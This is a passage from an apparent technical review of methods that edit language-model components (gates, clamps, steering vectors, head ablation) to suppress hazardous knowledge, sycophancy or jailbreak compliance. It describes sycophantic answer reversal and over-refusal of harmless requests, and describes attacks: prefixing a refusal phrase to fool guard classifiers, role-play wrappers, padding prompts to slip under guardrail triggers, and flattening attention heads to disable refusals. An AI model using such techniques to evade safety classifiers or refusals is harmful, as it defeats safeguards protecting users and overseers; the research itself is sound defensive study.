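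In one test, Zhang and colleagues tried to suppress harmful answers. The share of harmful responses fell from 31.8 to 6.8 percent, while the helpfulness score on harmless requests fell from 100 to 95.4. With the best competing method, the harmful share was 7.5 percent and the helpfulness score was 93.6. The method's lead was larger on TOFU, which tests whether a model can forget invented authors. When the model had to forget 5 percent of the authors, the average of its forgetting and general-ability scores was 0.722, compared with 0.643 for the next best method. At 10 percent, the averages were 0.770 and 0.747.

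They also used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. MMLU, in the last column, is a broad exam of general knowledge.

| Zephyr 7B | Accuracy on hazardous questions | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 52.6% | 58.6% |
| Trained gates on random neurons | 30.1% | 56.9% |
| Trained gates on selected neurons | 24.4% | 57.7% |

Gates on randomly chosen neurons achieved about 80 percent of the reduction, so most of the effect came from training the gates, not from finding the right neurons. Orgad and colleagues' random control had no effect, but they zeroed a tiny number of weights instead of training gates. Training thousands of gates can apparently suppress the target through almost any large group of neurons. Selecting the neurons did suppress more of the target and preserve more general knowledge. But a good result from trained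 gates is weak evidence that the behavior is located in the gated components.

Another result suggests that the gates don't always erase knowledge from the model. On the physics, law and economics questions that Zhang and colleagues targeted, average accuracy fell from 51.9 percent to 14.7 percent. Guessing among four options would give about 25 percent. A model that scores well below chance may still have information about the right answer and be avoiding it, unless the low score comes from answers in an invalid format.

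Removing the restraints had modest effects. Dropping the comparison with the original model lowered accuracy from 46.3 to 44.0 percent on the subjects the model was meant to retain, and suppressed the targets slightly more. On TOFU, dropping it improved the combined score from 0.770 to 0.784. Dropping the penalty on suppression changed little, perhaps because the method had already limited the gates to 1 percent of the neurons.

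Zhang and colleagues did not release their code, so others can't easily check these numbers. One of their figures plots how strongly a token looks like an error against how much of its score comes from a few neurons, but the data are simulated, so the figure illustrates their hypothesis without supporting it. They also define a version with one fixed gate value for all the selected neurons, but give no results for it.

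### Training soft scores to make hard choices

Fractional gates can leave a model with thousands of partly suppressed components. A developer who wants a clear list of components to remove needs gates that end at 0 or 1. The developer can round fractional gates at the end of training, as Li and colleagues did, but the rounded model differs from the one that training optimized.

The *straight-through* method avoids this mismatch. A hard switch is difficult to train by gradient descent because a tiny change in its setting usually has no effect, so its slope is zero. The method therefore gives each component a soft score between 0 and 1. When the model runs, a score above 0.5 counts as 1 and any other score counts as 0. Training then calculates how to adjust the score as if the model had used the soft value. For example, a component with a score of 0.52 runs at full strength, but an update that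 lowers the score to 0.49 switches it off completely.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) used this method on guard models, which are language models that classify other models' responses as harmful or harmless. If someone inserts "I cannot fulfill your request" before a harmful answer, many guards may classify the whole response as harmless. The training data probably explain why. In one widely used dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful", so a guard can learn to rely on the refusal phrase and ignore the rest of the response.

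For each guard, Feng and colleagues collected up to 300 cases in which a refusal phrase changed a correct verdict. They added 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary compliant answers to preserve normal behavior. They then trained two *complementary masks*. If the mask M keeps a component, the mask 1 − M removes it, so the two masks divide the attention heads and neurons into two groups. The training minimizes

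**10 · error of M on correct verdicts + error of 1 − M on mistaken verdicts + γ · share of components in 1 − M**

Training is a soft search for a part of the model that reproduces the mistake, while the rest still gives the right verdicts. The user sets γ, which limits how much of the model can be removed. After training, Feng and colleagues performed a hard ablation by permanently setting the weights of the part to be removed to zero.

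Adding a refusal phrase to the start of a harmful response can change a guard's correct verdict. Across seven guards, the edit reduced the share of harmful responses for which at least one of three such phrases did this from 16.4 to 3.4 percent on average. On two other datasets, the share fell from 20.4 to 4.1 percent and from 17.0 to 4.0 percent. The edit also worked when the phrase came in the middle or at the end of a response, although all the training cases had it at the start. It worked least well on two guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, where about half of the failures remained.

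The component type made a large difference. The table shows the results for WildGuard 7B, the guard that the phrases fooled most often. F1 combines the share of harmful responses a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| What the masks could remove | Verdicts changed by a refusal phrase | F1 on unaltered responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.7% | 75.9% |
| Heads only | 16.0% | 76.5% |
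| Neurons only | 0.0% | 41.6% |
| Heads and neurons | 2.9% | 76.3% |

The perfect score for neurons is misleading because that version caught only 30 percent of harmful responses to begin with, so it had few correct verdicts to lose. The version that covered both types removed 8.6 percent of the components, far more than the tiny share of weights that Orgad and colleagues zeroed. Raising γ from 5 to 15 reduced the share of removed components from 10.4 to 7.4 percent, while the failure rate rose from 2.5 to 4.3 percent.

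Part of the improvement may come from a general shift toward the verdict "harmful". For most guards, the mistaken verdicts that 1 − M had to reproduce were all "unharmful", so the training could also pick out components that favor this verdict regardless of the response. Llama Guard 3 1B's results fit this explanation. After the edit, it caught 77 percent of harmful responses, up from 64 percent, but its F1 fell slightly, which implies that the share of its alarms that were correct fell from about 70 to 56 percent. The other guards' F1 on the same test also changed little, by between −2.9 and +2.8 points.

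The penalty γ controls the number of removed components only indirectly. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, instead trained a straight-through mask that selects exactly k heads, to find those that affect whether a model reports a change to its own activations. They settled on k = 32, about 3 to 4 percent of all heads. On validation data, these heads had a larger effect than random sets of 32 from the same layers.

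### Turning features down by different amounts

Fixed rules can also give each component its own gate without any training. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, did this with sparse-autoencoder features. They wanted a model to forget one invented author from TOFU and remember the others. For each feature, they calculated

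**c = average activation on the target author − average activation on other authors**

and selected the K features with the largest values, trying K from 50 to 500. They rescaled these values so that the most specific selected feature had c̃ = 1 and the least specific had c̃ = 0. Each feature's gate is then

**g = exp(−4 · c̃)**

| Rescaled specificity c̃ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
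| Share of activation kept | 100% | 37% | 14% | 5% | 2% |

The method almost removes the most specific feature and leaves the least specific one in the group unchanged. It therefore weakens features less when the target shares them with other authors. The user chooses K and the constant 4, which sets how steeply the gates fall.

The number of features in the autoencoder also matters. Hatua and colleagues measured *selectivity*, the increase in the model's loss on the target author divided by the increase on the others. A value of 1 means the edit raises the loss equally on both.

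| Features in the autoencoder | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16,000 | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64,000 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Larger autoencoders helped in the larger models but slightly hurt in the smallest. A likely reason is that a larger autoencoder can split a broad feature into narrower ones if the model represents the subjects separately. Among the 2,048 most specific features, the overlap between those active on the target author and those active on the others fell from 90 to 47 percent in GPT-2 Large as the autoencoder grew, but rose to almost 100 percent in GPT-2 Small. The best layer for the edit varied across models with no clear pattern, so a user has to test several.

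Selectivity is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the effect was. A value of 6 could mean that the loss rose by 0.6 on the target and 0.1 on the others, or by 0.006 and 0.001. In the second case, the model would have forgotten almost nothing. The edited model also runs on the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of the original activations, so some of the increase in both losses may come from reconstruction errors.

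All four models have about a billion parameters or fewer. The suppression also works only while the autoencoder runs as part of the model. Unlike a constant gate on a head, the suppression can't be multiplied into the existing weights, because the encoder's nonlinear step lies between the activation and the gate.

### Acting only when a detector fires

All the gates described so far apply to every input, so turning down a feature that responds to both dangerous biology and ordinary medicine affects both. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this with *dynamic guardrails*, which clamp features only when the prompt as a whole appears to concern the target subject.

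The method first compares how strongly each sparse-autoencoder feature responds to hazardous and ordinary texts, using squared activations. From the features with the highest ratio (typically the top 5 percent), it keeps the ones that respond most strongly to the hazardous texts. Between 10 and 20 features worked best. It then calculates, for any text x,

**ρ(x) = tokens at which at least one selected feature is active ÷ all tokens**

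To set the threshold, the user calculates ρ for every text in the retain set and picks a percentile of those values, usually the 95th. If 95 percent of the texts have a ρ below 0.10, the threshold is 0.10. A 200-token prompt with 30 active tokens has a ρ of 0.15, which is above the threshold, so the method clamps every selected feature to a large negative value, −c, at every token. If a prompt has a ρ of 0.08, the method leaves the model unchanged.

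Muhamed and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with the biology questions from WMDP. They kept only questions that the unedited model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, so its starting score was 100 percent. For each method, they reported the settings that suppressed hazardous knowledge the most while keeping at least 99 percent of the model's accuracy on MMLU.

| Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU subset |
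|---|---|---|
| Clamping features whenever they are active | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| Fine-tuning (RMU, the best of several methods) | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

The first row shows an earlier method by Farrell and colleagues, which has no trigger. Muhamed and colleagues also tested their own features without the trigger, and clamp values above 100 removed the hazardous knowledge but lowered MMLU accuracy. With the trigger, MMLU accuracy stayed above 99 percent and the hazardous score was similar or better, so the trigger accounts for much of the advantage.

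The percentile determines the rate of false triggers, so at the 95th percentile about 5 percent of the retain texts set off the trigger. Percentiles above 95 let more hazardous questions through, and those below 90 did more damage to general knowledge. Muhamed and colleagues prove that no other detector with the same rate of false triggers would catch more texts about the target. Their proof assumes the odds that a text concerns the target never fall as ρ rises.

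An average score can understate the harm from false triggers, because the average loss is the rate of false triggers multiplied by the loss on a triggered prompt. If clamping lowered accuracy by 20 points when triggered, and 5 percent of ordinary prompts triggered it, average accuracy would fall by only one point. The users who sent those prompts would still get a badly impaired model, because the clamp acts at every token.

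Ordinary users are also most likely to meet false triggers in subjects close to the target, which the biology test largely leaves out. Its 305 MMLU questions covered history, computer science, geography and human aging. With the guardrails, the model answered about two fewer correctly, both on human aging, the closest of the four subjects to biology. For the cybersecurity test, the researchers replaced computer science with biology, so that test also left out a neighboring subject.

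A second benchmark, MUSE, is harder in this respect because the texts to forget and the texts to keep are similar. In one part, both are BBC news articles. Muhamed and colleagues lowered the percentile to 90 there to catch more of the target. The score for knowledge of the target articles fell from 29.5 to 0.4, while the score for the articles to keep fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. The score for reproducing the target articles word for word fell by less than half, from 21.2 to 11.8.

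The trigger can work without examples of the target. Muhamed and colleagues selected 20 features whose written descriptions matched "Biology" or "Cybersecurity", and did better than the fine-tuning method. Without a retain set, they could not set the threshold from a percentile, so they tried a range and found that 60 percent worked best for biology and 20 percent for cybersecurity. A threshold that works for one subject may therefore fail badly on another.

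Because ρ is a share of all tokens, a user may also be able to lower it by adding unrelated text. If a 50-token hazardous question activates the features at every token, its ρ is 1. If the same question follows 950 tokens of unrelated text, ρ is 0.05. A developer could reduce this risk by calculating ρ over short stretches of text, though this would probably cause more false triggers.

### Adding a vector instead of multiplying

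Instead of scaling what a head produces, one can add a fixed vector to it. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, used this method, called *steering*, to stop models from abandoning correct answers when a user expresses doubt. For each head, they trained a probe to tell apart conversations in which the model gave in and conversations in which it held firm. The probe's weights define a direction, and the edit moves the head's output along it:

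**new output = o + α · σ · u**

Here u is the direction scaled to length 1, σ is a scale factor and α is the strength. A negative α moves the output away from giving in.

The head from the earlier example shows how this differs from a gate. It pushed toward compliance with strength 6 on prompt A and 1 on prompt B.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 | 1 | 5 |
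| Multiplied by 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| With −3 added | 3 | −2 | 5 |

Multiplying a head's output by a small number shrinks the difference between its values on the two prompts, so the output carries a weaker signal about the input. Adding a steering vector shifts both values by the same amount, so the difference stays the same. It also changes the output along only one direction, whereas a multiplier scales everything the head contributes, including information for unrelated tasks. However, unlike a small multiplier, steering changes the output even on prompts where the head was adding nothing.

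The person applying the method chooses α and the number of heads, starting with the heads whose probes are most accurate. Genadi and colleagues tested combinations of the two. More negative values of α generally reduced sycophancy and left the accuracy of first answers fairly stable, but the model's predictions moved further from those of the original model as the strength grew. The table shows how often each model replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one after the user objected.

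| | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random vector at the heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Learned vector at the heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Learned vector at MLP layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Learned vector in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The location of the steering mattered more than the probe's accuracy. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6 percent accuracy, yet steering there had no clear benefit. The attention heads where steering succeeded attended most to the user's objection and the model's own apology, which may explain why steering these heads works better.

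Llama's result is much stronger than Gemma's. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of the full dataset. If the test set was that size, the unedited Gemma gave in on 35 of 86 correct answers and the steered Gemma on 31 of 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For Llama, the counts would be 44 of 85 and 21 of 84. But a random vector produced about a third of Llama's improvement, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the heads in any direction.

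Steering helped less when Genadi and colleagues applied the same settings to other question sets. On MMLU, steering lowered Llama's rate from 63.9 to 58.8 percent, while the plain instruction to stay truthful lowered it to 58.3 percent. On a set of science questions, steering lowered Llama's rate from 53.4 to 46.7 percent, while the instruction lowered it to 49.6 percent. Gemma's rate fell from 52.0 to 44.4 percent on MMLU but barely changed on the science questions.

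## Comparing both treatments on the same components

Most of the studies described so far used either removal or scaling, and each chose its components differently. Comparing their results can't show which treatment works better, because any difference may come from the components. A fair test keeps the model and the components fixed and changes only the treatment. Few researchers have run one, and their results conflict. In one study, removing attention heads worked, but scaling the same heads by half had little effect. In another, setting a feature to zero left the model's answer unchanged, and only a large negative value altered it.

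### Halving heads and removing them

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) made one of the most direct comparisons in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. Their paper is mainly about a kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to behave the same way whether or not misleading text surrounds a request. They used the attention head experiments to find out why jailbreaks work when a user wraps a harmful request in other text, such as a role-play in which the model is an unfiltered AI.

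Their first idea was that a wrapper draws attention away from the request itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B it did, but to the same extent whether the model went on to comply or to refuse. The amount of attention a wrapper attracts is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. The researchers then looked for individual heads that affect it:

1. Measure how each head's output changes on a set of training prompts, and make a shortlist. They tried three measures: the change in the output's length, its variance, and its largest changes at single tokens.
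2. Zero the shortlisted heads on the training prompts, and keep the ones whose removal lowers compliance the most.
3. Test those heads on jailbreak prompts that played no part in the selection.

The researchers multiplied the outputs of the selected heads by 0.5, 1.5 or 2, or added a bias to the heads' attention scores, and compared the results with zeroing the outputs. The unedited model complied with 74 percent of the new prompts. Scaling and biasing changed this rate only weakly and inconsistently, even for heads that had mattered when zeroed. Zeroing reduced it much more, especially for heads they had shortlisted by the change in output length. The paper gives the size of these effects only in charts.

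Gautam and colleagues tested the same edits on ordinary instructions, with and without a harmless wrapper, because a model that refuses everything would also comply less often. They found that the model's behavior stayed close to normal, but they still call removal a coarse edit.

The result is useful but narrow. The description of the experiment doesn't name the model or mention a control with randomly chosen heads. Jailbreaks can be fragile, so removing almost any heads might have disrupted some jailbreaks. The selection also favored removal, because the researchers kept heads for which zeroing had worked. A search for heads that respond to halving might have found different ones.

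Only one of the three multipliers, 0.5, weakens a head. The other two amplify it, so only one value allows a comparison between partial and full removal. Amplification can also be effective. Liu and colleagues made a small Qwen model correct more false claims by doubling the output of ten neurons.

### Why halving a head may change nothing

A threshold could explain the difference between halving and removing. The numbers below are invented to illustrate it.

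Suppose a model's margin for complying is 3.0, where a positive margin means that it favors complying over refusing. One attention head supplies 3.5 of this margin, and everything else in the model adds up to −0.5. If the rest of the model stays the same when the head changes, then

**margin = −0.5 + 3.5 · g**

| Gate g | Margin | Favored response | Chance of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | Comply | Over 99% |
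| 1.5 | 4.75 | Comply | 99% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 3.0 | Comply | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | Comply | 78% |
| 0.14 | −0.01 | Refuse | 50% |
| 0 (removed) | −0.5 | Refuse | 38% |

Halving the head leaves a margin of 1.25, so the model still favors complying, while removing the head lowers the margin to −0.5, so the model favors refusing. The favored response changes when the gate falls below 0.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.14. Someone who tested only gate values of 0.5, 1.5 and 2 would see no change in the favored response and might conclude that scaling the head doesn't work.

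The last column treats the margin as the logarithm of the odds of complying. It applies when the model picks its response at random according to these odds, as chatbots often do. Halving the head then lowers the chance of complying from 95 to 78 percent. The sudden switch appears only when the model always gives the more likely response.

Results over many prompts also depend on how much the margin varies between prompts. Suppose the head adds 3.5 to the margin on every prompt, so halving it subtracts 1.75. If every margin is near 3.0, halving the head changes no favored responses and removing it changes all of them. If the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 7, halving the head changes a quarter of the favored responses and removing it changes half, so halving has half the effect of removal.

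Gautam and colleagues didn't report margins, so it's unclear whether a threshold explains their result. A threshold can't easily explain why the effects of scaling were inconsistent as well as weak, because in this simple picture weakening the head always makes compliance less likely. In real models, later layers respond to the change and can push the margin either way.

A developer can look for a threshold by measuring the margin at several gate values, such as 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0, instead of counting refusals at a single value. The best value may differ even between related models, as Keng and Sun's fitted gates did.

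By the same arithmetic, removal can fail. If the margin is 5.0 and the head supplies 3.5 of it, removing the head leaves a margin of 1.5, so the model still complies. To change the response, the gate has to fall below −0.43, which means reversing the head's effect.

### When zero is too weak

*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) found that removal was too weak for a feature in Gemma 2B that responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. The feature's activation reached 10.9 on hazardous-biology questions and 2.6 on ordinary web text. The paper used an early clamping method, which dynamic guardrails later outperformed.

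The researchers gave the model a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in captive and wild bats, which it normally answers correctly. They replaced the feature's activation with a fixed value at every token where the feature was active.

| Value imposed on the feature | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Correct, with a probability above 99% |
| −5 | Almost no change |
| −10 to −15 | Probability shifts toward one wrong option |
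| −18 to −20 | Wrong, with a probability above 99% |

Clamping to values as low as −20 barely affected the model's predictions on ordinary text. Below −20, the answer stayed the same, but the loss on ordinary text rose by several orders of magnitude, though from a very low level. Accuracy on unrelated exam questions didn't fall until the clamp went below −30.

Clamping the feature to −20 is much stronger than removing it, because the clamp pushes the residual stream almost twice as far in the negative direction as the feature ever pushed it in the positive one. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer with near certainty, so other parts of its activations must have carried enough information. The negative clamp apparently works by adding a signal against the right answer, so it can work even if the model still has the knowledge.

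Changing the order of the four options gives a partial check. With the clamp in place, the model answered the bat question wrongly in 19 of the 24 possible orders, compared with about 18 expected from guessing. For other features and questions, it answered wrongly in anywhere from 2 to 24 orders, so testing a single order can make an edit look much more thorough than it is.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the change matters. Whenever one of the original features was active, they clamped a randomly chosen feature instead. In Gemma 2 2B, this suppressed hazardous knowledge much less and damaged predictions on ordinary text more. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked as well as the original ones, so a large disturbance at the right tokens may be enough to produce wrong answers in that model.

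The same study also compared clamping a feature to a negative value with multiplying it by a negative number. Multiplying by −5 turns an activation of 1 into −5 and an activation of 10 into −50, while clamping to −20 gives −20 in both cases. Both methods suppressed about the same amount of knowledge, but clamping had fewer side effects, especially with several features at once. A likely reason is that multiplying produces extreme values wherever a feature is already strong.

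Clamping 10 to 20 features could suppress a large share of the hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2 2B, but it lowered accuracy on unrelated exam questions more than fine-tuning did at a similar level of suppression. On ordinary web text, clamping did less damage than fine-tuning. Clamping features to negative values can succeed where removing them fails, but the user has to find a value that suppresses the unwanted behavior without damaging the model's other abilities.

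### When zero is too destructive

Setting a component to zero can also do more damage than adjusting it. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) compared neuron pruning with a method that moves a neuron's values toward their normal range. The goal was to make models lose one skill, such as writing Python code, and keep another, such as school mathematics.

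In Gemma 2B, two neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords also responded to numbers. Setting such a neuron to zero removes its contribution to both skills. The alternative, *Neuron Adjust*, changes a neuron only when its current value looks more typical of the unwanted skill.

To prepare, they run the model on examples of both skills and record each neuron's average value and standard deviation, measured just before the neuron's nonlinear function. They assume that both sets of values follow a bell curve. When the model is in use, they calculate how likely the neuron's current value v is under each curve. If v fits the skill to keep at least as well, it stays. Otherwise, the method usually replaces it with

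**new value = μ_keep − σ_keep · (v − μ_forget) ÷ σ_forget**

where each μ is an average and each σ is a standard deviation. The probability of replacement is p_forget ÷ (p_forget + p_keep), where the two p's are the heights of the curves at v.

For example, suppose the goal is to suppress code, and a neuron's activation averages 4 on code (standard deviation 1) and 1 on mathematics (standard deviation 0.5).

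| Current value | Better fit | Chance of replacement | New value if replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mathematics | 0% | – |
| 2.5 | Code | 94% | 1.75 |
| 5 | Code | Nearly 100% | 0.5 |

The minus sign in the formula switches which side of the average the value falls on, so a value one standard deviation above the code average becomes one standard deviation below the mathematics average. This scrambles information about code while keeping the neuron within a range common for mathematics. Pruning would set the neuron's output to zero in all three cases.

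Li and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, which is much larger than most models in this area of research. Pruning worked when they wanted the models to lose mathematics and keep coding. But when they tried to remove coding and keep mathematics, pruning only 0.01 percent of the neurons, which would be about 46 in Llama 3 8B, made the models produce nonsense.

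Neuron Adjust didn't cause this collapse, even though the researchers applied it to 0.5 to 3 percent of the neurons, at least 50 times as many. Adjusting more neurons suppressed the target skill further and had little effect on general knowledge, but suppressing mathematics slightly reduced coding ability.

This is weaker evidence against zeroing than it looks, because the two methods chose their neurons differently. Neuron Adjust selected the neurons whose average value differed most between the skills, while the pruning method ranked neurons by their relative importance to each skill. The pruning method may have zeroed a few neurons that the whole model depends on, and zeroing a few critical weights was enough to destroy OLMo's ability to predict text. Testing whether the zeroing or the choice of neurons caused the difference would require zeroing the neurons that Neuron Adjust selected,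 or adjusting the ones that pruning removed. Li and colleagues also report the best of three runs for each experiment, so typical results may be worse.

Neuron Adjust had trouble with skills that overlap. When researchers used it to suppress one language at a time in Llama 3 8B, it worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi, but suppressing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also substantially impaired at least one other language. The method treats each neuron separately, so it can't use combinations of values that may be typical of German even if each value is also common in other languages.

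The most selective method in the study, *Key Space Detection*, left all the neurons unchanged. It records the usual range of every neuron in an MLP layer on examples of the unwanted skill. If all the neurons fall within their ranges at once, the system stops and replaces the answer with a message that the query is not valid. For most skills, this lowered performance on the target by more than 80 percent and on everything else by less than 10 percent. Because the method only filters on the model's activations, the skill remains in the model, and the filter can miss requests unlike the examples used to set the ranges.

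The *hard-mask* variant of *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, which uses one fixed gate, could have provided a comparison on identical neurons, but Zhang and colleagues give no results for it. Running it with the gate at 0 and at 0.5, alongside the trained gates, would have shown whether the gate's value matters when the neurons stay the same.

The closest substitute for a direct test on the same components is a comparison of trained gates with LLM-Eraser, a separate pruning method. The gates scored better on forgetting invented authors while keeping general ability (0.770 against 0.703 when the model had to forget 10 percent of the authors). They also reduced accuracy on hazardous questions to 24.4 percent, compared with 25.8 percent for pruning. Because LLM-Eraser both selects and changes parts of the model differently, these results can't establish that partial gates work better than setting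 the same components to zero.

### Changing where a head looks

Where a change acts on an attention head can matter more than the size of the change. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared changing a head's attention pattern with changing its output.

The researchers flattened a head's attention by multiplying its query or key matrix by a number close to zero. This makes the attention scores nearly equal, so the head gives nearly the same weight to every token it can attend to. With ten tokens, each gets about 10 percent. They shrank a head's output by multiplying its value matrix by a number close to zero. They call this "scaling", but it is almost complete removal. The experiment therefore compares two near-total interventions and provides little evidence about partial scaling.

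This invented example shows how the two treatments can differ. A prompt has ten tokens, one of which is a harmful word. An attention head's score is 5 for that word and 0 for each of the others. The harmful word's value pushes toward refusal with strength 6, and each other token's value pushes against refusal with strength 2.

| Change to the head | Attention on the harmful word | Push toward refusal |
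|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 5.5 |
| Query matrix halved | 58% | 2.6 |
| Query matrix near zero (attention flattened) | 10% | −1.2 |
| Value matrix halved | 94% | 2.8 |
| Value matrix near zero (output removed) | 94% | 0 |

Removing the head's output leaves later layers without its signal that the prompt is harmful. Flattening is worse because it makes the head push against refusal, as if the prompt were harmless. This is an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

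Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on heads that support refusal, so a larger effect in their experiment means a less safe model. They found heads that mattered across a whole set of harmful requests by measuring how much removing each head changed the main patterns in the model's final activations. They also chose heads separately for each request, by measuring how much removing each head changed the model's predictions.

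The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of harmful requests the model answered, averaged over edits of one to five heads.

| Model and choice of heads | Test set | Attention flattened | Output shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, same heads for all requests | Malicious Instruct | +68 | +2 |
| | JailbreakBench | +63 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B, heads chosen per request | Malicious Instruct | +46 | +22 |
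| | JailbreakBench | +50 | +30 |
| Vicuna 7B, same heads for all requests | Malicious Instruct | +11 | +13 |
| | JailbreakBench | +33 | +8 |
| Vicuna 7B, heads chosen per request | Malicious Instruct | +20 | +15 |
| | JailbreakBench | +33 | +10 |

In Llama 2, flattening had a far larger effect than shrinking the output, and flattening a single head disabled most refusals. In Vicuna, the gap was smaller, and shrinking the output had a slightly larger effect on one test. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads matter for safety mainly because they pick out the important information in a prompt. In another test, they gave a safety-trained model the attention weights it had before that training, and it stayed almost as safe. The ability to pick out harmful words may therefore come largely from the original training on text, and other parts of the model may turn that signal into a refusal.

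The comparison is flawed, though, because each method ranked the heads by the effect of its own intervention. In Llama 2 the two top-ten lists hardly overlapped, so the table compares flattening one set of heads with shrinking a mostly different set. The effect of shrinking the heads most sensitive to flattening could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

The scoring was also crude. The researchers excluded very short and repetitive text, then counted a response as harmful if it contained no words or phrases from a list that included "I cannot" and "illegal". Nobody checked whether the answers would help someone cause harm. Removing more than about three heads often produced meaningless strings, which the researchers counted as safe, so the effects of larger edits are hard to interpret.

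Gautam and colleagues also changed the heads' attention patterns, by adding a bias to the attention scores, and found little effect. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' result, because a bias shifts some attention toward or away from certain tokens and can leave much of the pattern intact, while flattening erases it. The two studies also targeted different heads. Gautam and colleagues worked on heads whose removal made the model comply less, whereas Zhou and colleagues looked for heads that help it refuse.

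A developer could suppress unwanted behavior by flattening heads that pick out the information the behavior depends on. Like a constant gate, this change can be stored in the weights, by scaling each head's query matrix rather than its key matrix, which several heads may share. But a flattened head still adds an average of everything in the prompt to the residual stream, so the developer needs to check how that average affects responses to ordinary requests.

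Even completely removing heads that appear closely linked to a behavior can have almost no effect on that behavior. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) zeroed up to 20 refusal-linked heads in each of three models, and almost all the refusals remained.

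## Measuring what else the model lost

Suppressing one behavior can damage abilities that the developer meant to leave alone. This *collateral loss* can be large even when the edit looks small. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamped a single feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to make it refuse harmful requests more often.

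| | Unedited | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model had become worse at answering, not just more cautious. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other.

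### Where the loss comes from

Many components serve more than one function. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measure the resulting damage by how far an edit moves the activation along the directions of other features:

**collateral damage = average over other features f of (f · (new activation − old activation))²**

All the vectors have length 1. If an edit changes the activation's component along another feature by 0.3, that feature contributes 0.09 to the average. A feature at right angles to the change contributes nothing. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so the researchers estimate the average from activations on ordinary text. In Qwen 2.5 14B, this measure closely tracked the loss of accuracy on six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

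Removing a component removes all its functions on every input. Scaling it down leaves part of each function, and conditional gating limits the loss to inputs that trigger the detector. But soft methods often change many more components. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained gates on thousands of neurons. Clamping a feature to a negative value also disturbs the model more than removing the feature does.

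Damage also occurs when an edit pushes activations outside their normal range, because later layers never learned to handle such values. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true:

**dose = 2 · (m − v) ÷ Δ**

Here v is the imposed value, m is the midpoint of the component's normal values on the two prompts, and Δ is the component's normal value on the other prompt minus its normal value on this one. A dose of 1 leaves the component at its normal value, 0 sets it to the midpoint, which removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives it the value from the other prompt.

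The head in the earlier example, whose output always lies between 9 and 11, might output 11 on this prompt and 9 on the other.

| Change to the head | Value imposed | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 |
| Replaced with its average | 10 | 0 |
| Halved | 5.5 | −4.5 |
| Set to zero | 0 | −10 |

Setting the head's output to zero takes it furthest from its normal range, but halving it also takes it well outside. Replacing the output with its average keeps it within that range, so a soft change like halving can take the output further from normal than a hard change like replacement.

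Steering can change activations far more than a change of task normally does. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that the steering vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. Vectors of natural size had little effect.

Running the model on a sparse autoencoder's imperfect reproduction of its activations adds a further source of loss. Developers can avoid this by adding back what the autoencoder missed:

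**new activation = edited reproduction + (original activation − unedited reproduction)**

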